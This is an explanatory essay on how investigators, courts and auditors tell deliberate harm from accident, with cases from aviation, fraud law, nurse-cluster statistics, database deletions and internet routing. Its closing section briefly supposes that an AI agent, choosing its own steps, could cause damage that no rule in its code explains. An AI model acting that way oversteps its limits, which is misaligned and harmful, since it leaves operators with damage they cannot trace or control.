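The case for counting motive is that it is relevant. If serious trouble is three times as common among pilots who crash on purpose as among other pilots, as in the example above, finding it should triple the odds of intent. With no other evidence, that raises the probability of intent only from about one in 345, the rate of suicide among fatal accidents in 2003–2012, to about one in 116. But if the flight data already put the probability at 50%, the same finding raises it to 75%. Refusing to consider motive would also hurt innocent people, because evidence that a pilot was content and had holiday plans would not count in the pilot's favour.

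Some evidence that people loosely call motive is much stronger than this. One pilot in the Lewis group telephoned his former girlfriend to say he was going to kill himself in his aircraft, and crashed it after a flight of about five hours. His threat is evidence of purpose, whereas the breakup is only a possible reason for crashing. Records made before the event are also less open to hindsight bias than interviews held after it. German prosecutors found, for example, that the Germanwings co-pilot had searched online for ways to kill himself and for information about cockpit doors.

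The main argument against counting motive is that investigators usually search hardest in the life of the person they already suspect, and a determined search of almost anyone's life will find a quarrel, a debt or an odd remark. Motive also has the most influence when the physical evidence is evenly balanced, so an error about its strength does the most damage then. If the true ratio in the evenly balanced case were 1.5 instead of three, the probability would be 60% instead of 75%, and nobody has measured the ratio well enough to choose between them. Counting motive could also make flying less safe. Bills and colleagues note that some pilots hide psychiatric treatment to keep flying. If a diagnosis could later count as evidence that a pilot had murdered his passengers, more pilots might avoid treatment.

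An investigator who accepted these objections would use motive only to explain an act that other evidence had shown to be deliberate. This rule would have protected Hartwig. It would also leave some deliberate crashes unexplained, particularly where the wreckage or the recorders are missing, and exclude evidence in a suspect's favour as well as evidence against him.

The objections apply more to how investigators use motive than to motive itself. An engineer can test gunpowder without knowing about a dead man's insurance policy, and can record a conclusion before anyone mentions it. Interviewers can ask the same questions about everyone who had access to the controls, and can ask what would have been different if the person had been happy. With those precautions, a motive deserves a little weight in deciding whether an act was deliberate, and a clear statement of intention deserves much more.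 Investigators who don't take these precautions would do better to leave motive out until they have settled what happened.

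## Inferring intent from conduct

A clear statement of intention is good evidence of purpose, but most people who do harm deliberately never make one. What suspects say afterwards is less reliable, because guilty people deny things and innocent people sometimes confess. In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland tried Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse, for murdering patients. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), she had reportedly confessed to two killings during a 23-hour interrogation and later retracted it. A judge excluded the confession because her interrogators had used illegal coercion.

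Courts usually infer intention from what a person did. In *United States v. Norris* (1953), a case about a tavern owner whose books left out some of his takings, a federal appeals court said prosecutors need not prove wilful tax evasion by direct evidence.

By Bayes' rule, hiding a body is evidence of murder only if murderers do it more often than people who kill by accident or in self-defence. Courts seldom have figures for how innocent people behave, and most mistakes in inferring intent come from guessing those figures.

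### Concealment, flight and lies

Lawyers use the term "consciousness of guilt" when they argue that a person who hid evidence, ran away or lied knew the act was wrong. The leading American decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hickory v. United States* (1896). Sam Downing, a 19-year-old also known as Sam Hickory, killed Joseph Wilson, a deputy marshal who had come to arrest him over some whiskey. Downing testified that Wilson had fired first. He also admitted hauling the body a mile and a half on a wagon, dumping it at a gulch and hiding Wilson's pistol, saddle and coat.

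The trial judge told the jury to treat as an axiom that "the wicked flee when no man pursueth" and that innocent people stand their ground. The Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction, holding that jurors may weigh concealment and flight with the other evidence, but that neither creates a legal presumption of guilt. The Court quoted an older judgment about a man whose niece had disappeared. He presented another girl in court as his niece, and when the court discovered the substitution, he was convicted of murder. The niece later turned up alive.

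The inference has four steps:

1. The accused hid evidence, fled or lied.
2. He did so because he believed he was guilty of something.
3. What he felt guilty about was the crime charged.
4. He was right to think himself guilty of it.

The inference from conduct to a belief in guilt is the easiest step to challenge, because fear of a false accusation can produce the same conduct. Downing could expect little sympathy for killing a marshal even if his story was true. If he had denied killing Wilson, his concealment would have been strong evidence that he did it. But he admitted the killing, and the concealment did little to show whether it was murder or self-defence.

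Even when conduct shows guilt about something, it may not show guilt of the crime charged. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), a federal narcotics agent went to James Wah Toy's laundry in San Francisco at about six in the morning and pretended to be a customer. When the agent showed his badge, Toy slammed the door and ran to the bedroom where his wife and child were sleeping. The government argued that this confirmed a tip that he sold heroin. The Supreme Court thought it just as likely that he wanted to keep out an intruder. It repeated its own warning from *Alberty v. United States* (1896) that innocent men sometimes flee because they fear arrest or do not want to be witnesses. Toy also told the agents that he had smoked heroin at another man's house the night before, so he might have run because of that even if he had never sold any.

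*Wong Sun* concerned whether the agents had grounds for an arrest, but the Court said this question was "inescapably related" to the value of flight as evidence at trial.

Timing helps to distinguish fear from guilt. Panic over a death can explain what somebody does afterward, but not why he disabled a camera an hour earlier.

### Badges of fraud

People who commit fraud usually plan the concealment from the start. Judges have long used lists of suspicious features, called badges of fraud, to recognise fraud. The expression goes back to Twyne's Case, which the Court of Star Chamber decided in 1602. A man called Pierce, who owed money to Twyne and to others, secretly gave Twyne everything he owned. When an under-sheriff came to seize goods for another creditor, men acting for Pierce and Twyne fought him off in Twyne's name.

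John Hawarde, who attended the court and took notes, lists seven badges in his report of the case, *STAC 5/A23/21r*. The gift covered all of Pierce's goods, and the deed was backdated and made by him alone. He kept the deed, went on using and selling the goods, and told nobody about the gift until the sheriff came. The remaining badge is the intent to defraud the other creditors, which is odd because the badges are supposed to prove that intent. The judges had direct evidence of it, however, because the scrivener who drew up the deed testified that this was the deed's purpose.

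Pierce did owe Twyne money, so the gift could have been an innocent repayment of a debt. But that did not explain why Pierce kept selling goods he had given away.

The modern American list of conduct that can show intent to evade tax comes from *Spies v. United States* (1943). Spies had neither filed a tax return nor paid his tax, and the trial judge told the jurors that they could infer attempted evasion from those two failures. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because attempted evasion, the more serious crime, requires some positive act. The Court's examples include double sets of books, false entries or invoices, destroyed records, hidden assets and "any conduct, the likely effect of which would be to mislead or to conceal". People may fail to file because they are ill or disorganised, and Spies said he had been physically ill and psychologically disturbed, but such conditions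 rarely explain why someone keeps a second set of books.

The reasoning is that honest people rarely arrange their affairs in these ways, so an accused who did so in several of them meant to deceive. The claim about honest people is the weakest premise. Spies had asked for some of his income in cash, moved it by armoured car and banked it in relatives' names, but he said he had motives other than evading tax. A man hiding money from his wife might do all of these things, so several badges can have a single cause unrelated to tax. The Court left Spies's explanation to a jury but added that a tax-evasion motive need only play some part in the conduct.

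### Repetition and the doctrine of chances

Several strange accidents are harder to put down to chance than one. Lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of chances. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore illustrated it with a hunter whose companion's bullet whistles past his head. The hunter may blame bad aim, but if it happens again and a third bullet hits him, he will conclude that his companion meant to shoot him.

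The best-known example is Rex v Smith (1915), the "brides in the bath" case. George Joseph Smith went through marriage ceremonies with Bessie Mundy, Alice Burnham and Margaret Lofty under various names. Each woman drowned in a bath in their lodgings between 1912 and 1914, soon after making a will in his favour. Smith was tried only for Mundy's murder, and the defence suggested she had had a fit. The jury convicted him, and the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that the jury could hear about the other two deaths in deciding whether Mundy's was an accident.

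The argument does not depend on Smith's being a bad man, which is why courts that distrust evidence of character will often accept it. It runs as follows:

1. The three deaths were alike, and nobody picked them out of a larger number to make a pattern.
2. If they were accidents, each was rare, and one did not make another more likely.
3. Three such accidents to one man's wives would be extraordinarily improbable.
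4. Murder explains them much better.

The premise that innocent accidents would be rare and unconnected is usually the easiest to attack. A family with an inherited heart condition may lose several children, and a surgeon who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients than her colleagues. Nobody found a common innocent cause for the deaths of Smith's wives. There was also no dispute about whether each death counted, since all three women had plainly drowned in baths.

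### Fraud and error in an audit

Auditors apply similar reasoning to company accounts, where honest mistakes are common. Their main international rules on fraud are in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The standard attributes a false figure to fraud if the action behind it was intentional and to error if it was not. Fraud also involves deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. The standard has no middle category like the law's recklessness, so a manager who signs off figures without caring whether they are true is hard to classify.

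Suppose a bank can recall a company's loan if the company's annual sales fall below £10 million. The company's financial year ends on 31 December, and an auditor is checking which sales belong to that year.

| What the auditor finds | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One sale delivered on 3 January but recorded in December | A clerk typed the wrong date | Other sales around the year end |
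| Twelve January sales recorded in December, and none the other way | The software uses the date of the order | Other months |
| No such errors in other months, and the twelve raise sales from £9.92 million to £10.01 million | Staff were late closing the books | Delivery notes |
| Four delivery notes dated December, though the customers' copies say January | Someone "corrected" the notes to match the ledger | Who changed them, and on whose orders |

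Honest errors tend to go against the person who makes them as well as in their favor. In *Spies*, the Supreme Court cited the number of people who overpay their tax as a sign that innocent mistakes are common. In the 1941 fiscal year, the revenue service issued 73,627 certificates for excess income tax, more than half of them without a claim from the taxpayer.

If honest misdating were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all twelve errors favouring December would be 1 in 4,096. But if a software quirk sends 80% of errors that way, the chance is about 1 in 15. The pattern is much weaker evidence of intent until the auditor has ruled out an innocent cause that would produce it. The altered notes are stronger evidence, because a software setting does not change a date on paper.

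The standard requires auditors to test entries made at the end of the period even if they see little risk of fraud, and to investigate further if a document may not be authentic. They must not design their tests to favour management's account. The amount involved matters less than who was responsible. If the finance director ordered the changes, the auditor would ordinarily treat even a trivial sum as important, and would have to reconsider everything else the director had said. The auditor does not decide whether fraud has occurred in law.

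Intent is harder to infer from estimates, because there may be no document to alter. A company has to guess, for example, how many customers will not pay. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in Fraud Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that managers' bias may be intentional or not, and that the board treats it as fraudulent when they intend to mislead. Auditors must compare earlier estimates with what happened, but an honest optimist will also err in the same direction every year. Estimates that were cautious in good years and generous whenever the company was about to miss a target would be more suspicious.

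### The case of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, went to prison largely because of a pattern of suspicious deaths and resuscitations during her shifts. After a child in her care died suddenly, her hospital searched for other such cases, and investigators then did the same at other hospitals where she had worked. A court in The Hague sentenced her to life imprisonment in March 2003 (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008, *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*). In 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

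The figures covered three wards and 1,734 shifts. De Berk worked 201 of them, and 14 of the 27 "incidents" happened during her shifts, when one would expect about three. The court's expert, the law psychologist Henk Elffers, put the probability of this by chance at 1 in 342 million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, show how much that number depends on his method.

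| Method | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| Elffers: each ward separately, results multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| Same assumptions, wards combined | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Nurses differ in how many incidents they meet | 1 in 49 |

Elffers had calculated a p-value for each ward, the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were involved. Multiplying p-values makes anyone who works on many wards look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of one half on each of 20 wards would have a product of about one in a million.

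He also assumed that every nurse is equally likely to meet an incident on any shift. Gill and colleagues instead let the rate vary from nurse to nurse. In their model, the probability of meeting at least *k* incidents is

(m / (1 + m))^k

where m is the expected number. With m = 3.13 and k = 14, this gives about 0.021, or 1 in 49. Rates might vary because nurses work different hours, have different patients or differ in how readily they call a doctor. The model assumes a lot of variation, however. In two out of three pairs of nurses, one would have at least twice the other's rate, and the paper gives reasons for expecting differences but no measurements of their size. The figure of 1 in 49 is therefore uncertain too. An early version of the paper gave 1 in 9, but it used revised data that the three later rejected, and Green and colleagues say that the probability may have been as high as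 1 in 25.

No formula could have corrected the flaws in the data. Investigators had no formal definition of an incident, relied partly on the memory of witnesses who knew de Berk was under suspicion, and discarded incidents outside her shifts. Some medical experts called an incident suspicious explicitly because she had been present, according to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021). At the children's hospital, all eight recorded incidents fell in her shifts and none in the other 887 shifts. Under Elffers's assumptions, the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 9 million, but if people had overlooked six incidents on other nurses' shifts, the probability would be 1 in 6,329.

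The appeal court said that it had not relied on statistics. It treated one or two murders as proved by medical evidence, then accepted the others partly because so many incidents on De Berk's shifts seemed very improbable. This applied the doctrine of chances without numbers, which was no safer than using them, because the court could not see how the missing incidents and the differences between nurses affected the improbability. The toxicological argument about the death that had started the investigation later failed. De Berk left prison in 2008, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

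In their guidance on such cases for the Royal Statistical Society, Green and colleagues warn against confusing the probability that so many deaths would occur by chance with the probability that chance explains the deaths. With millions of nurses and doctors in the world, some will have extraordinary runs of bad luck. Proven killers among them are so rare that, before any evidence is considered, the odds against any one person being a killer are millions to one. If the odds of guilt start at 1 to 5 million, a cluster of deaths that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance raises them only to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. As with pilot suicides, the count of proven killers may miss some cases.

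The report also recommends that investigators look for other causes. On one ward, more patients died in the mornings, when more nurses were on duty, so for most full-time nurses, more deaths occurred during their shifts than outside them. On a neonatal ward in England, deaths rose when the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula. The report recommends withholding from some investigators facts that might bias them, which here could mean the duty roster.

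A cluster is a good reason to start an investigation, which should then look for other kinds of evidence. Colleagues of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, first noticed the high number of deaths among his patients, but a police inquiry in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police then learned of suspicious changes to patients' wills in his favour, and found that he had given healthy people lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their records to make them look ill. Like the altered delivery notes, these false records are hard to explain by bad luck.

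Investigators had nothing comparable against de Berk, but they had her diary, which mentioned "a very great secret" and a "compulsion" on a day when a patient had died. She said she was writing about reading tarot cards.

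## Carelessness and attack in organisations and internet routing

The Dutch hospitals that suspected Lucia de Berk relied partly on witnesses' memories to decide which incidents to count. Investigators of a deleted database or diverted internet traffic usually have better records, because computers log commands and messages to the second. The logs often show quickly which account or network the damage came from. They are much less useful for judging whether the person responsible was careless or malicious.

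### Two kinds of insider

Security specialists use the word insider for anyone whose work gives them access to an organisation's systems. The best-known definitions come from CERT, a computer-security division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insider cases since the early 2000s.

CERT defines a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access and intentionally exceeded or used it in a way that harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or systems. An unintentional insider has the same kind of access but causes harm, or makes serious harm much more likely, without malicious intent. *Categories of Insider Threats*, a paper from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance that cites CERT's guide, gives accidental disclosures, phishing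 and lost records as examples.

The two definitions can overlap. Suppose an accountant breaks company rules by copying client files to her home computer to finish a report, and a burglar steals the computer. She intentionally exceeded her access and the files are no longer confidential, so she arguably fits the definition of a malicious insider. But she meant no harm, so she also fits the other definition. James Reason would have called her act a violation. An employer deciding whether to call the police would have to consider her motive as well as the rule she broke.

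The person named in the log may also not be the one who acted. The insider research surveyed in *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) distinguishes traitors, who abuse their own access, from masqueraders, who use somebody else's. An investigator therefore has to show that the employee was using the account before asking what the employee intended.

### GitLab: the wrong server

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. On the evening of 31 January 2017 its main database was overloaded, partly by spam, and the standby copy on a second server had fallen too far behind to catch up. To restart the copying, engineers had to empty the standby's data folder and refill it from the main server. One of them emptied it, but the copying program then hung without explanation.

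According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer guessed at about 23:30 that the earlier attempts had left stray files behind, and decided to empty the folder again. He ran the command on the main server, db1, instead of the standby, db2. He noticed and stopped it within seconds, but only about 4.5 of the 300 gigabytes remained, according to GitLab's first account of the incident (2017).

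He made two errors. Running the command on db1 was a slip in Reason's sense, because he meant to run it on db2. Deciding to empty the folder again was a mistake, because the copying program had not failed. It was silently waiting for the main server to start sending data. A colleague who had been away that evening later explained that this was normal. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists tiredness first in its title. GitLab's postmortem does not mention tiredness, though its timeline shows that the overload began more than four hours before he ran the command.

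The backups failed too. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database, so it stopped with an error every time, and the mail system rejected the warnings it sent. GitLab had never switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because staff assumed the other backups were enough. It recovered from a copy about six hours old and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

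The engineer who deleted the data had made that copy himself, to test the database. This is good evidence against sabotage, since someone planning to destroy the data would have had little reason to copy it that afternoon and leave the copy in place. During the repair, GitLab also published its working notes, in which the engineer named himself, and streamed the work on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers at a time.

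### The Akhter brothers: 96 databases after a dismissal

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a company in Washington, D.C., that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies and stored data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* (2026).

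A grand jury indicted them that November. The expanded charges, in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), allege this sequence:

| Time on 18 February | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Sohaib's account stops working |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb succeeds |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and orders its deletion |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs "after deleting databases" |
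| 5:14 | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb promises to clean up |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks how to clear all the logs on a Windows server |
| 5:52 | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies about 1,805 government files to a USB drive |

The indictment also alleges that three days later a co-conspirator reinstalled the operating systems on both brothers' work laptops, which wiped them.

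Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The court's calendar lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December. The plea and verdict do not necessarily establish every entry in the table, because a jury does not rule on each allegation and a defendant who pleads guilty to some counts does not admit all the others.

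Prosecutors also had a recording of the brothers talking. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, the company recorded the meeting in which it dismissed them. The manager left within two minutes, but the brothers stayed in the call. The recording picked up Sohaib asking whether his brother was still connected, and then talking about deletion.

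The company made its own error by cutting off one brother's access but not the other's. The Internet Security Alliance's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006), which draws on CERT's research, had already recommended deactivating access after dismissal.

### What separates the two deletions

| | GitLab | Akhter case |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During a repair that required the same command on another server | Minutes after dismissal |
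| Access | Current, and needed for the task | Ended by the dismissal, though one connection still worked |
| Extent | One folder, for a few seconds | About 96 databases in under an hour |
| Logs | Published | Allegedly, a search for ways to clear them |
| Reporting | The same evening, by the company and the engineer | None |

Timing can suggest that someone meant to cause harm, but it is not enough to establish it. A dismissed employee might log in to rescue family photographs, and an angry one might do damage months before being dismissed. Access after dismissal shows that the person broke a rule, but not that he wanted to cause harm. Locking other users out of a database before deleting it shows that the deletion was not a slip, but does not by itself show malice, because an administrator retiring an old database might do the same.

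The logs are stronger evidence. Conduct that lawyers offer as consciousness of guilt often has another explanation, such as fear of a false accusation. But the question Muneeb allegedly asked at 4:59 mentioned both the logs and the deletions, and he had been deleting for only about three minutes, which was hardly enough time to be accused of anything. An engineer who has just wiped the wrong server has a reason to keep the logs, because he needs them to repair the damage.

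Prompt reporting is the feature a saboteur could most easily imitate. He could wait for a night when his job required a risky command, run it on the wrong machine and raise the alarm himself. An investigator who suspected this would check what he had done beforehand, such as whether he had disabled the backups. At GitLab, the backups had been failing because of a version mismatch, and the only good copy existed because of the engineer.

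### The false-alarm problem

To catch a malicious insider before the deletion, many employers run software that flags unusual behaviour, such as large downloads or logins at night. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are malicious. Its software flags 90% of the malicious employees and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
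| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged people, or about 8%, are malicious. Under Bayes' rule, the flag multiplies the odds that a person is malicious by its likelihood ratio of 90, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 11.

Catching all ten culprits instead of nine would raise the share to only 9%. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise it to 47%, so a company choosing between two products should usually care more about false alarms than about detection. If the software checks everyone monthly and flags innocent people at random, it will flag about 11% of them, or over 1,100 people, at least once within a year. In practice it would probably flag the same night-shift workers again and again, which would produce fewer suspects but treat them more unfairly.

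A second flag adds little if it has the same cause as the first, as when someone on a business trip logs in both from abroad and at night.

How an employer should respond to an 8% probability depends on how much the response would harm innocent employees. Saving a copy of the flagged person's logs, which the 2006 guide also recommends, would do an innocent employee little harm, but suspending all 109 people would harm about 100 innocent ones. Some safeguards don't depend on suspecting anyone. Requiring a colleague's approval for any bulk deletion might have stopped both the GitLab engineer and Muneeb Akhter. GitLab chose instead to make recovery easier and to show more clearly which server an engineer was using. It argued that a safer delete command would guard against only that one command and not, for example, a failing disk. Replit made a similar choice when it separated test data from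 live data.

### How networks announce routes

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no central office directs traffic between them. Each network has a number and holds blocks of addresses. It uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks it can deliver to. Each neighbour adds its own number to the message and passes it on, so a distant router receives a path, a list of the networks between it and the destination.

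An address block looks like 191.96.129.0/24. The number after the slash, n, gives the size of the block:

Number of addresses = 2^(32 − n)

A /24 block therefore has 256 addresses and a /22 block has 1,024. If a router has routes for both a large block and a smaller one inside it, it uses the smaller block's route for traffic to addresses in the smaller block. If two routes are for the same block, the network follows its commercial preferences, and between equally preferred routes it tends to choose the shorter path.

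BGP itself does not check whether a network holds the addresses it announces, so one wrong digit can divert somebody else's traffic. *BGP hijacking classification* (Cho, Fontugne and colleagues, 2019) describes an operator who in May 2016 meant to announce 191.96.129.0/24 and typed 191.86.129.0/24. The mistyped block lay inside a larger one that another network was announcing, so routers that accepted the announcement preferred the wrong route.

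Another common error occurs in padding, where a network repeats its own number in the path so that the route looks longer and draws less traffic to one link. To repeat the number three times, an operator of network 47868 should type it three times. If the operator types "3" instead, the network announces that the addresses belong to network 3.

### Four routing incidents

On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, under a government order to block YouTube, announced a route that led nowhere for 256 of the 1,024 addresses YouTube was announcing as a single block. Pakistan Telecom meant the route only for Pakistan, but its provider in Hong Kong, PCCW Global, accepted it and passed it on, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours. Under the Model Penal Code's scheme, Pakistan Telecom would have acted purposely in blocking YouTube in Pakistan and probably no more than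 negligently in causing the outage elsewhere.

The theft from users of MyEtherWallet, a site for managing the cryptocurrency ether, began with a similar message. On 24 April 2018 the network of a small provider in Ohio announced several blocks of 256 addresses that belonged to Amazon and contained servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. For about two hours, false servers answered in their place and sent people looking for MyEtherWallet to an imitation of it. Browsers warned that the imitation's security certificate was invalid, but some visitors ignored the warning and logged in, and the thieves took about $150,000 in ether.

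The outcome differed because the traffic was handled differently when it arrived. i.lease's *What Is BGP Hijacking?* explains that dropping the traffic causes an outage, answering it allows impersonation, and forwarding it lets someone read it on the way while everything appears to work. A fake wallet site has no innocent use, so it establishes intent, but a routing message does not show what will happen to the traffic.

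Facebook's routes disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021, and its services were unreachable for about six hours. By the company's account, an engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure the capacity of the links between its data centres, and the command disconnected all the data centres because a bug in a checking tool failed to block it. Facebook's name servers, cut off from the data centres, then automatically withdrew their own routes. Some people suspected sabotage, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, had accused the company on American television the previous evening of putting profit before safety. Routing data could not rule this out, because an insider who wanted to take Facebook offline would have caused the same withdrawals. The evidence for an accident is the company's own explanation.

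The timing was even more suggestive in the Venezuelan case. On 2 January 2026, CANTV, the state-owned telephone and internet company, passed routes it had received from one of its providers, the Italian company Sparkle, to another, GlobeNet of Colombia. Engineers call this a route leak, since a customer should not carry traffic between its own providers. Hours later, American forces struck Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to FastNetMon's *Venezuela’s routing anomaly and the bigger problem with BGP security* (2026), the security engineer Graham Helton drew attention to the leak on his blog and raised the possibility that somebody had used it to gather intelligence.

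Bryton Herdes, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, thought an accident more likely. Herdes, in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, gives several reasons:

- CANTV had caused eleven leaks since the beginning of December.
- It had padded many of the leaked paths, in one example by listing its own number nine times in a row, which makes a route less attractive. Somebody trying to draw traffic in would do the opposite.
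- The leaked addresses belonged to Dayco Telecom, a customer of CANTV, so CANTV was already in a position to see traffic bound for them.
- The leaks began more than twelve hours before the strikes.

The padding is the best of these arguments, because it concerns what the leak could achieve. Dayco was CANTV's customer, which explains why CANTV itself had little to gain, but this is weaker evidence against an outsider who had got into CANTV's equipment and wanted to send the traffic elsewhere. The timing is weak evidence either way, since anyone collecting intelligence for a raid would want it beforehand. Herdes concluded that it was impossible to determine definitively what had happened.

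The history of leaks makes the coincidence less remarkable. If the eleven leaks in about five weeks had all fallen on separate days, any particular day would have had roughly a 30% chance of one. Some came in clusters, so the true chance is lower, but it is not remote.

APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) gives another reason to expect such coincidences. When a route disappears, routers try one backup path after another, and some of these paths briefly break the rules. Cloudflare's public monitor reports a leak if even one message contains such a path. In one example from March, each faulty message circulated for less than a second. The main leak Helton highlighted was a brief variant of an existing one. It appeared while one of Dayco's blocks was recovering from an outage, and the older form replaced it about 30 seconds later at the observation point the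 article examined.

### Sorting errors from attacks automatically

Researchers have tried to separate errors from attacks using routing messages alone. Cho and colleagues divided suspicious announcements into four types: typing errors, padding errors, changes of origin (a new network announces the block) and forged paths. They conjectured that the two kinds of operator error point to accidents and that the other two are more likely to be malicious. Their program uses five features:

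- how many keystrokes separate the announced block from one that the network really holds
- how many keystrokes separate the two networks' numbers
- whether the supposed origin is a small number next to the victim's, as a padding error would produce
- whether a minor network appears between two major ones, where traffic would not normally pass
- how much the networks that usually carry traffic to the destination have changed

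The keystroke test is persuasive because an attacker picking a target for its value would rarely land by luck on one of the few blocks that a typing error could produce. Only about 60 of the roughly 16 million possible blocks of 256 addresses differ from 191.96.129.0/24 by one changed digit. But for a network that holds thousands of blocks, many more blocks differ from one of its own by a digit, and an attacker could deliberately choose one of these to have an excuse.

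The program sorted 67 of 70 labelled events correctly (95.71%). The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers took 35 of the labels from a monitoring service's alarms, partly by looking for blocks or numbers that resembled the network's own, and the program looks for the same resemblance. The labels for attacks came from articles in which experts had called an event suspicious, so a high score shows only that the program agrees with the experts, who may be wrong about intent. Of 2,418 alarms from the monitoring service, the program classified 4% as typing errors, 1% as padding errors and 2% as forged paths. The remaining 93% or so were changes of origin, a category that includes thefts, misconfigurations and ordinary business arrangements.

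In *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers*, Testart, Richter and colleagues (2019) examined networks' behaviour over years instead of single events. They found 23 networks that operators had repeatedly accused of hijacking on a mailing list, and compared them with networks that had joined a routing-security initiative or that the researchers had good reason to trust. They used snapshots of global routing taken every five minutes from 2014 to 2018. They compared features such as how long a network kept announcing each block of addresses, how many other networks saw the announcement, how scattered the blocks were and how often another network claimed the same ones. For example, British Telecom announced a slowly growing set of blocks and kept them for years, while Bitcanal, a known hijacker, announced almost 1,200 in about three years, many only briefly.

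This applies the doctrine of chances to networks and has the same weakness, because a badly run network keeps making the same error, as CANTV apparently did. Testart and colleagues trained a program on the known cases and applied it to the rest of the internet, where it flagged about 900 networks. Some showed signs of malicious activity, but others had misconfigured their own equipment, had announced other networks' addresses for harmless reasons, or appeared in the data only because of a third party's error. The false-alarm arithmetic applies here too, since known hijackers are a tiny fraction of the roughly 75,000 networks in the data. The list can help an operator decide whose announcements to examine closely, but being on it doesn't show that a network is guilty.

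Calling an event a hijack does not establish intent. Jaw, Müller and colleagues (2024), who set out to reproduce the Testart study, define route hijacks as illegitimate announcements made "intentionally or unintentionally". A ten-minute announcement of somebody else's addresses that does not look like a typing error may be a test, a failed attack or an engineer's mistake. Routing data also identify only the network that made the announcement, and the person responsible may have broken into that network.

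Records from inside a network can often show whether a leak was accidental when outsiders cannot tell. On 22 January 2026, less than three weeks after the Venezuelan strikes, Cloudflare caused a leak. For 25 minutes its router in Miami announced routes to other companies' addresses, including Meta's, and drew in traffic it should not have carried. Someone who saw only the routing messages might have suspected interception. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, printed the lines that an automated change had deleted from the router's configuration, and explained how the remaining rule let internal routes out. The router discarded much of the stray traffic, up to about 12 gigabits per second, which an interceptor would have wanted to keep. For CANTV, Herdes could only suggest what the faulty rule might have been.

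## What intent could mean for a machine

When a Cloudflare router leaked routes in January 2026, engineers traced the leak to a faulty rule in its configuration and did not need to consider intent. Intent is harder to ignore with an AI agent, because the agent chooses its own steps and can do damage that no rule in its code explains. The agent may not have a mind where investigators could look for an intention. But courts have long attributed knowledge and intent to companies and to the owners of computer programs, and a few researchers have defined intent in ways that could apply to a machine.

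### Companies that know more than their staff

Since 1909, American courts have been able to attribute to a corporation the knowledge and purposes of employees who act within their authority. If that were the only rule, according to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, managers could avoid criminal liability by dividing the work so that no employee knew all the facts.

A federal appeals court closed much of this gap in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). James McDonough withdrew large sums in cash on 31 visits to one branch, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The bank failed to report these withdrawals, although it had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000, even one split between cheques. According to LexPlug's summary, the court held that a corporation can wilfully break such a rule through the collective knowledge of its employees or through flagrant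 indifference to its duties.

Suppose a teller knows that a customer withdrew $12,000 but not that the bank must report it, and a compliance officer knows the rule but not about the withdrawal. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the bank knows both facts, although no person does. In effect, the doctrine penalises the bank for failing to bring the facts together, which looks more like negligence than knowledge. Courts have used it only sporadically, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, objects that the law applies the same doctrine of knowledge to every corporation, regardless of size and industry.

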